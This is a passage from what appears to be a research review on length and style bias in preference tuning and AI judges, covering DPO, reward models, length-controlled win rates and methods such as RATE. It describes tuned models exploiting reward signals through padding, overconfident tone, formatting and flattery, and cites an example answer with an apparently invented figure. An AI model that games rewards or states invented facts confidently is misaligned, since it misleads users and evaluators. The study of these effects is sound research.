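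The only comparison that also scores the supervised model is in an appendix. Park and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback, first with supervised tuning and then with DPO. They scored all three models on both turns of MT-Bench, a first question and a follow-up.

| Model | Score, first turn | Score, second turn | Mean score | Length, first turn | Length, second turn | Mean length |
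|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.84 | 5.00 | 5.92 | 258 | 247 | 252 |
| DPO | 7.14 | 5.81 | 6.48 | 292 | 260 | 276 |
| DPO with length penalty | 7.29 | 5.71 | 6.50 | 295 | 243 | 269 |

The regularised model gained 0.58 points over the supervised one, about as much as ordinary DPO (0.56). This is limited evidence that the gain does not depend on length, because the penalty barely changed the length of the answers. Regularised answers were 7% longer than the supervised ones on average, against 9% for ordinary DPO, and in the first turn they were the longest of all. The second turn is more informative because the regularised answers were slightly shorter than the supervised ones and still scored 0.71 points higher, close to ordinary DPO's gain of 0.81. On this small test, with one run per model, most of the second-turn gain did not need extra length.

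None of these experiments measured formatting, tone or confidence. An example from the appendix shows why these traits matter. A user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul rental truck. The supervised model answered "No." The model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a rambling paragraph about driver's manuals and packaging waste. The regularised model replied in two sentences that renters need a driver's licence and at least 2.5 years of driving experience. Park and colleagues chose the example because GPT-4 preferred only this last answer to the one in the data set. The 2.5 years appears to be invented, and such a precise figure makes the answer sound authoritative. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still exploit other traits when length is penalised.

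ODIN, which Lichang Chen and others introduced in 2024, applies a similar remedy to ordinary reward models. It trains a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, so that reinforcement learning can use only the quality output. Park and colleagues regard their own method as the DPO counterpart of ODIN, which they credit with a meaningful improvement in length-controlled performance. In length-desensitised DPO, Liu, Bai and colleagues give less weight to the part of the longer answer that runs past the end of the shorter one.

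### When other traits take over

Lamparth and colleagues argue that corrections of this kind can shift a bias to another trait instead of removing it. A reward model's score depends on many traits, and several of them tend to occur together. If training penalises one, a model can still raise its score through the others. They call this reward bias substitution.

Confidence is a likely substitute for length. Caveats take up words, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores even when the answers are correct. A length penalty then gives the model a second reason to drop them. To test this, Lamparth and colleagues repeated their GRPO tuning of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this time subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score $R$:

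$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

With $\lambda = 8$, the penalty is 0.08 per token, or 1.2 for a 15-token caveat. Lamparth and colleagues trained four models for each of three values of $\lambda$. They tested the models on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer to a factual question and states how likely that answer is to be right.

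| | Before tuning | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

At $\lambda = 8$, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points, though the four models differed a good deal and the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Stated confidence rose and became a worse guide to which answers were right. Tuning without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the harm. There was no clear change in whether the models gave in when the user questioned their answers.

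The figures are weaker evidence of a shift towards confidence than Lamparth and colleagues suggest. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, but about four fifths of that increase came from a fall in accuracy and only one fifth from a rise in confidence. They did not test whether the reward model gave these answers higher scores for confidence, or whether the model refused more often.

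The harm also appeared mainly where the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. At $\lambda = 4$, answers were about as long as before tuning (188 tokens against 192), and the changes in accuracy and confidence were within the margin of error. With only four models per setting, a moderate effect could have been missed. Still, the experiment gives weaker evidence against a penalty that only cancels the growth caused by tuning.

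This experiment can't show how much of a preference gain remains without the advantage of length, because the starting model had already gone through Meta's own tuning and nobody compared the tuned answers with the original ones side by side. A gain that survives a length correction could still come from a confident tone, since a length-controlled win rate doesn't correct for tone. A model trained without a reward for length could therefore keep its win rate by sounding more certain.

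### Corrections that pass their own test

Researchers usually check a length correction by measuring whether the corrected reward still tracks length on a fixed set of answers. But tuning produces new answers, for which reward and length may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved to another trait. Their proof constructs four cases that look identical on the fixed set and differ only in the starting model, but have different outcomes after tuning. Measuring the tuned model's own answers for quality and the other traits does distinguish these cases, provided the researchers have listed the right traits.

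They found the same problem in practice. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best one, with and without a published length correction. One correction, by Huang and others, fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all the AlpacaEval answers pooled, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the only ones that compete with each other, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The correction had overshot, so the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers.

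On AlpacaEval, the corrected reward models' picks won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected models' picks. A second correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length signal from the reward model's internal activations. Its picks won 51.5% to 54.4% with four of the reward models and 46.2% with the fifth. Removing length from the reward therefore made little difference to the quality of the chosen answers, as GPT-style judges measure it at equal length. These tests compare two ways of choosing answers, so they do not show how either compares with a supervised model.

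In the same paper, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works that try to correct a bias in preference learning. Twelve report better results on the tuned model's own answers, but none of the twelve tracks enough other traits to rule out substitution or measures confidence on those answers. They count Park and colleagues' paper among five in which quality fell in at least one setting, possibly because of its slight decline on the Reddit summaries.

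Other traits, such as flattery, may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. Training that rewards brevity could therefore favour flattery, although the length penalty in their study did not.

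### Style shortcuts when lengths are nearly equal

A model can also learn a preference for style from pairs in which length doesn't indicate which answer is preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap way to make preference pairs, in which a larger and a smaller model answer the same prompts and the larger model's answer always counts as preferred. The two models format their answers differently, so the formatting can reveal which model wrote each answer.

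Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have some feature, such as a bulleted list, and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. If the two models answer independently, a rule that looks only at this feature finds the preferred answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

When the larger model's answer is always labeled better, a rule can predict the label by picking the answer with a list and guessing when both or neither has one. If the larger model uses lists in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, this rule is right 70% of the time without using the content. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because the models still differ in how often they use lists. When many models supply the answers and a judge decides which is better, a given habit appears sometimes in the winning answer and sometimes in the losing one, so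 it is a weaker clue.

Curci and colleagues started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data contain answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge. Curci and colleagues then had fixed pairs of models answer the same prompts.

| Source of the pairs | Preferred answer longer (%) | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, many models | 55.3 | 64 |
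| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7 | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 47.7 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 43.8 | −8 |

Length is a strong clue to which answer is preferred in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but not in the OLMo pairs. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers to maths problems using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, but not length. They tested it on one of the OLMo pairs and on a second pair chosen as an extreme case. It ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time in one data set and 100% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covers only maths answers, where models differ in habits such as how they mark the final result, so formatting may be a weaker clue on other prompts.

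The DPO loss used here divides each log ratio by the length of the answer, so a longer answer can't earn a higher implicit reward just by having more tokens. The next table shows the effect of DPO on the supervised version of OLMo 2 1B, using four tests with checkable answers. The first row gives percentage scores and the others give changes in percentage points. IFEval tests instruction following, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the other two test maths.

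| | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 61.6 | 26.9 | 14.6 | 51.9 | 38.8 |
| DPO, pairs from many models | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| DPO, pairs from two models (average) | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The middle row is good evidence that the preference stage improves accuracy. DPO raised accuracy by 4.8 points over supervised tuning alone, even though the longer answer won only 55% of the time in the preference data and the loss was adjusted for length. The result also did not depend on a judge that might favour length or formatting. SOS-Bench, by contrast, found little gain in accuracy from DPO. The data may explain the difference, since the original OLMo pairs mostly cover instruction following, maths and code, and three of the four tests measure instruction following or maths. But the 4.8-point gain comes from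 a single model with 1 billion parameters.

The last row shows the opposite case. DPO learned to tell preferred answers from rejected ones much more accurately with pairs from two models than with pairs from many (a difference of about 27%), yet the trained model's test accuracy did not improve. Curci and colleagues attribute this to formatting shortcuts. They did not test this directly by removing the formatting from the pairs, and the datasets also differed in that only the original had an AI judge.

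To separate the effect of the judge from the effect of using a variety of models, the paper also tested pairs drawn from nine models without a judge. Benchmark scores decided which model's answer won. Four finished chat models were trained on these pairs and, for comparison, on two-model pairs. The nine-model pairs gave a larger average gain for three of the four, for example 2.0 points instead of 0.8 for Gemma 2 2B, but the gain stayed well below that from the judged data. Variety therefore accounts for part of the difference. The paper reports no win rates, so it is unknown whether a judge would have preferred the models trained on two-model pairs despite their flat accuracy.

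Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, planted a shortcut in the training data so that the cause would be known. They used DPO to tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs in which the safe answer always won and usually contained more copies of one emoji, then tested it on pairs where the emoji pattern was reversed. To counter the shortcut, they added ties, which are pairs with the same content but different numbers of emoji, where each version wins half the time. The model favoured the safe answer in 59.3% of the test pairs when 500 ties were chosen at random, and in 68.4% when 500 ties were chosen because the model already strongly preferred one version. The method requires changing an answer's style without changing its content, which is easy for emoji but hard for length.

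## What the corrections can and cannot separate

The studies give different estimates of how much of the gain comes from length. OpenAI's regression put the share at about a third ("Length control in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study"), and AlpacaEval's regression put it at 9% to 14% for two purely supervised models ("Supervised and DPO models before and after the length correction"). Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gain ("PPO with a reward for length alone"). Controlling for style moved the experimental Llama 4 Maverick down only three places ("Style control on Chatbot Arena"). DPO raised a judge's scores without raising knowledge scores on SOS-Bench ("Preference gains against checkable correctness"), but it added 4.8 points of accuracy to a small OLMo model ("Training with the advantage of length removed"). These studies used different models, judges and tasks,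 and their methods also measure different things.

### Six methods compared

The last two methods in the table are new here. One gives both models the same word limit, and the other rewrites an answer in a different style with the aim of keeping its content.

| Method | Question it answers | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length buckets | Which model writes better answers of a given length? | Answers that share a bucket are typical of the rest | Few answers share a bucket, or the buckets are so wide that lengths still differ |
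| Regression on length or style | How often would the model win if both answers had the same length or style? | The formula has the right shape, and the trait carries no quality | It counts useful detail as length, and it extrapolates to lengths the model seldom writes |
| Length-blind reward in training | How much does tuning add when extra words earn nothing? | The rest of the reward keeps everything that raters value | Answers lose detail that some prompts need, or another trait takes over |
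| Checkable tests | Does the tuned model get more answers right? | Correctness on the tests stands in for what users want | The tests miss clarity and tone |
| Same length limit | Which model answers better within a fixed number of words? | Both models can keep to the limit, and the limit suits the prompt | A model loses for overrunning the limit, whatever its content |
| Rewriting with content fixed | How would the score change if only this trait changed? | The rewriter's side-changes are the same in both directions | Lengthening an answer adds content, and shortening it removes some |

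Length buckets failed on WebGPT because the supervised and tuned answers hardly overlapped in length ("PPO with a reward for length alone"). A regression still returns a number, but that number depends on the assumed curve relating length to preference. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that earlier corrections to reward models either don't specify the form of the length bias or assume it is linear. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023) say that correcting for length afterwards is hard without knowing how the judge's preference for length behaves on the given prompt. AlpacaEval's regression fits one length coefficient per model for all 805 prompts, so a request for a capital city gets the same coefficient as a request for an essay. Agreement with Arena's rankings can't show whether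 the curve is right, because Arena's voters probably favour long answers too ("Length-controlled AlpacaEval").

### The same word limit for both models

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that many prompts leave the right length open. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is on a phone, at a laptop or listening to a voice assistant. They therefore add a word limit to the prompt. For each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, they collected answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and set the limit at the length of the shortest one. The tested model's answer loses automatically if it exceeds the limit. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge compares it with that shortest answer without seeing the limit.

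Under these rules an answer over the word limit can't win, so a model that often exceeds it can lose many comparisons. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won 29.2% of comparisons overall, while Llama 3 70B Instruct broke it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Counting only the comparisons in which each model complied, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%. Which model looks better therefore depends on how much one cares about obeying a word limit, although the last two figures may not be directly comparable because the models may have complied on different kinds of prompt.

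Gains from training can be split the same way. Yuan and colleagues tuned Llama 2 70B with ordinary DPO and with a version that adds word limits to the preference pairs, which makes a preferred answer the rejected one if it exceeds its limit. Adding the limits raised the win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%. Among answers within the limit, the win rate rose only from 13.5% to 14.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better compliance.

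For another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, the paper's results before and after ordinary DPO allow a comparison between methods:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length with no limit (words) | 296 | 218 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 13.9 | 23.3 |
| Win rate under word limits (%) | 11.3 | 10.4 |

DPO made the answers a quarter shorter. According to the regression, the model improved by more than nine points, but the other two measures show a slight decline. That gain is a prediction for answers as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, which average 324 words, and the tuned model seldom wrote that much. The word-limit test compares answers the models wrote, though much shorter ones, and does not support a nine-point gain.

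Yuan and colleagues also asked one Llama 3 8B model for answers of various lengths and found that its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A correction that fully removed the effect of length would have kept the rate steady, unless the quality of the answers also changed with length.

Another check comes from Hu and colleagues, who scored the Tülu 2 models against GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers and then against answers whose length fell in the same 200-word band as the model's own. The last row of the table applies the log-odds calculation used earlier for DPO.

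| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (words), before and after DPO | 204 → 283 | 193 → 277 | 184 → 267 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 3.6 → 8.3 | 4.4 → 10.8 | 7.3 → 15.7 |
| Win rate at matched length (%) | 5.8 → 9.0 | 8.1 → 13.2 | 10.9 → 17.9 |
| Share of the gain that remains | 53% | 56% | 67% |

These shares are well below the 86% and 91% that AlpacaEval's regression left for other supervised models. They are rough, since the supervised 7B model won only about 29 of 805 comparisons. Matching may also remove too much of the gain. The supervised models' answers fall more often in the band under 200 words, where GPT-4 Turbo had to cut its own answer short. If those shortened answers lost useful content, the supervised model was compared with weaker answers than its tuned copy was. Hu and colleagues list as a limitation that the method assumes an answer keeps its quality when its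 length changes.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A more direct test of whether length wins votes is to lengthen an answer without adding information. But *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* notes that lengthening it may also change its fluency or style.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with such side-changes by rewriting twice. Take a long answer $y$. A language model rewrites it as a short one, with instructions to change nothing else, and then rewrites the short version as a long one. The estimate compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

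$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{short}),\text{long})\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,\text{short})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt and $\text{Re}$ is the rewriting step. For an answer that starts short, the order is reversed. If the rewriter tidies the grammar every time, both versions have tidy grammar, so its effect cancels.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, also fixing the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites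 correctly shows no effect.

The proof behind RATE assumes that a rewrite's side-changes don't depend on its direction, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the trait under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a rewriter can shorten an answer by dropping a detail but has to invent material to lengthen one. If the new material is useful, RATE counts its value as an effect of length.

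Even so, the results give reason to distrust simpler measurements. Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers gave. They suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One reward model built to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalise complexity.

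The method measures a reward model, and Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how well the result predicts the behaviour of a model tuned on that reward. They add that the method extends to a judge that compares two answers. A researcher could therefore rewrite a tuned model's answers at the supervised model's length and collect the votes again. This would come closer than any published correction to showing how much of preference tuning's gain over supervised tuning comes from length and style.

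### The argument for subtracting length

The case for correcting win rates rests on a short argument:

1. Preference-tuned answers are longer than supervised ones.
2. Longer answers win more often.
3. Length is not quality.
4. So evaluators should subtract the part of the gain that comes from length.

Preference tuning usually makes answers longer, but not always. DPO shortened the answers of Llama 2 70B Chat, and a Llama 3 model won more comparisons after DPO while its answers became slightly shorter. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) also reports from preliminary experiments that runaway length does not appear with every model and data set. A length correction has nothing to subtract when tuning leaves the length unchanged.

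Longer answers win more often on average. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, people and AI judges both slightly preferred the longer answer, people a little more so. The AI judges chose it about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. Beyond 100 words the preference weakened, possibly because the longest answers contained gibberish. But this is only a correlation, and the argument holds only if length causes the votes. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers even among those from the same model to the same prompt, but they warn that the longer answers may have been better.

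*Judging the Judges* gives cleaner evidence because it expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding content, so an unbiased judge should have called every pair of original and expanded answers a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Three of the five judges rewarded padding, with scores of +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two did not, with scores of −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

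*AudioJudge* (2025) reports a similar preference in models that judge spoken answers. On pairs that raters had scored as ties, every model tended to pick the longer response. The raters' scores already reflect whatever value they saw in the extra words, so the models must have given length more weight than the raters did.

### Is length quality?

A long answer can be bad, so length is not the same as quality, but the conclusion also requires that the extra words in tuned answers add no quality. The main objection to that claim is Hu and colleagues' argument that longer answers win because they have more information mass. In another of their tests, which supports this argument, lengthy answers that GPT-4 was told to fill with broad, unrelated details lost heavily to its ordinary ones. The judges in *Judging the Judges* could also recognise missing content. On 25 pairs in which the shorter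 answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

Bu and colleagues add that the value of length depends on the prompt. They argue that a request to explain something to a five-year-old benefits from a fuller answer, whereas a question about what makes garlic spicy needs a direct one. They trained reward models on WebGPT in four ways: with standard training, on length-balanced pairs, with ODIN's separate outputs for length and quality, and with their own method. Their method also separates length from quality, but then adds back part of the length score, in an amount the model predicts from the prompt.

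| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Errors on length-sensitive pairs (%) | Errors on length-neutral pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Removing length raised the error rate on length-sensitive pairs from 19.5% to about 45%. However, Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by reading the prompts. If "length-sensitive" means that the longer answer won, any model that leans towards length will do well on those pairs and badly on the others. In that case, the increase in errors is weak evidence of which prompts need long answers. Overall accuracy is better evidence, and ignoring length lowered it by three to four points.

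The same paper ran PPO with each reward model, and GPT-4o compared the results with the model tuned on the ordinary reward.

| Model | Length (tokens) | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 198 | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| PPO, balanced data | 125 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| PPO, ODIN | 206 | 28 | 41 | 31 |
| PPO, adaptive | 228 | 37 | 35 | 28 |

The ordinary PPO model's answers averaged 261 tokens. Leaving out ties, it beat the supervised model 76% of the time, a lead of 1.14 in log odds, and it led the ODIN model by only 0.10. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the ODIN model would lead the supervised one by 1.04, about nine tenths of the ordinary gain, with answers just 4% longer. On length-sensitive prompts, the ODIN model's share of the ordinary gain falls to about 70%, and on length-neutral prompts it gains more than the ordinary model. This is a rough estimate from one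 judge, GPT-4o, which is one of the judges that did not reward padding.

Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because extra words often carry something readers want, but some judges also reward padding. That bias justifies a correction, but regressing on length or comparing answers within length buckets also removes the preference for useful content. Training on the right pairs might separate the two. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* trains a reward model on pairs with similar content and different lengths, and on others with similar lengths and different content. The paper reports less length bias and more concise answers.

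### Over-correction and under-correction

Over-correction removes credit for useful detail along with credit for padding. Suppose a supervised model and its tuned copy answer 100 prompts. On 60 of them the answers are equally good and equally long, and the judge splits them 30 to 30. On the other 40 the tuned model's answer is 80 words longer because it includes a step the user needs, and the judge picks it 36 times. The raw win rate is 66%. A regression on length predicts 50% at equal length, because the tuned model won extra votes only where its answer was longer. The correction removes the whole 16-point gain, even though that gain came from including steps users needed.

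Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of over-correction. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one fixes it, or the targeted trait may have real value, in which case changing the strength generally does not help. The example above is of the second type.

Under-correction means leaving in the votes that other style traits won. Take the same 100 prompts, but let the two models' answers always match in length and content. The tuned model adds headings and bold text on 80 prompts, and the judge picks the formatted version 70% of the time. The expected win rate is

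$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.66$$

A length correction leaves the win rate at 66%, although the content has not improved. The 70% preference for Markdown is realistic, since Llama 3.3 70B's bias score for Markdown over plain text was +0.40 in *Judging the Judges*, which means 70 votes to 30 if there are no ties. The size of the error depends heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 would bring the win rate to 80%, and GPT-4o's +0.10 would bring it to 54%.

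If a tuned model adds useful steps and attractive headings, a length correction removes credit for the steps but not for the headings. The length-controlled win rate can therefore be too low or too high, depending on which error is larger.

### Who needs which number

Longer answers take more time to read. DPO added 79 words to the average answer of the 7B Tülu model, or about 20 seconds for someone who reads 240 words a minute. An AI judge's vote doesn't reflect that time. For a user who wants short answers, the most relevant figure is the win rate under a word limit set at the length the user would choose. The raw win rate may be more useful for a user who wants a thorough explanation, provided that people cast the votes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for length may partly be a natural wish for more detail, and they call for research on how long people want answers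 to be.

A developer ships whole answers, including their length and formatting, so the raw win rate among the product's own users is the natural target. The developer also needs to know whether a simpler method would win the same votes. When Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B their "quality enhancement" prompt, its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34.3% to 56.5%. This gain of 0.91 in log odds required no training and was larger than the 0.77 that DPO gave the supervised Mistral 7B. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a developer should try the prompt on the supervised model before running preference tuning.

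When two training methods produce answers of different lengths, the difference can hide whether one method teaches something the other doesn't. On Mistral Instruct, for example, CPO beat DPO on the raw win rate but lost to it on the controlled rate. For comparing methods, the controlled rate is the better starting point, reported together with the raw rate, the answer lengths and some tests with checkable answers. Researchers also have to decide which traits count as style before they see the results, because the choice can change which method wins. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.
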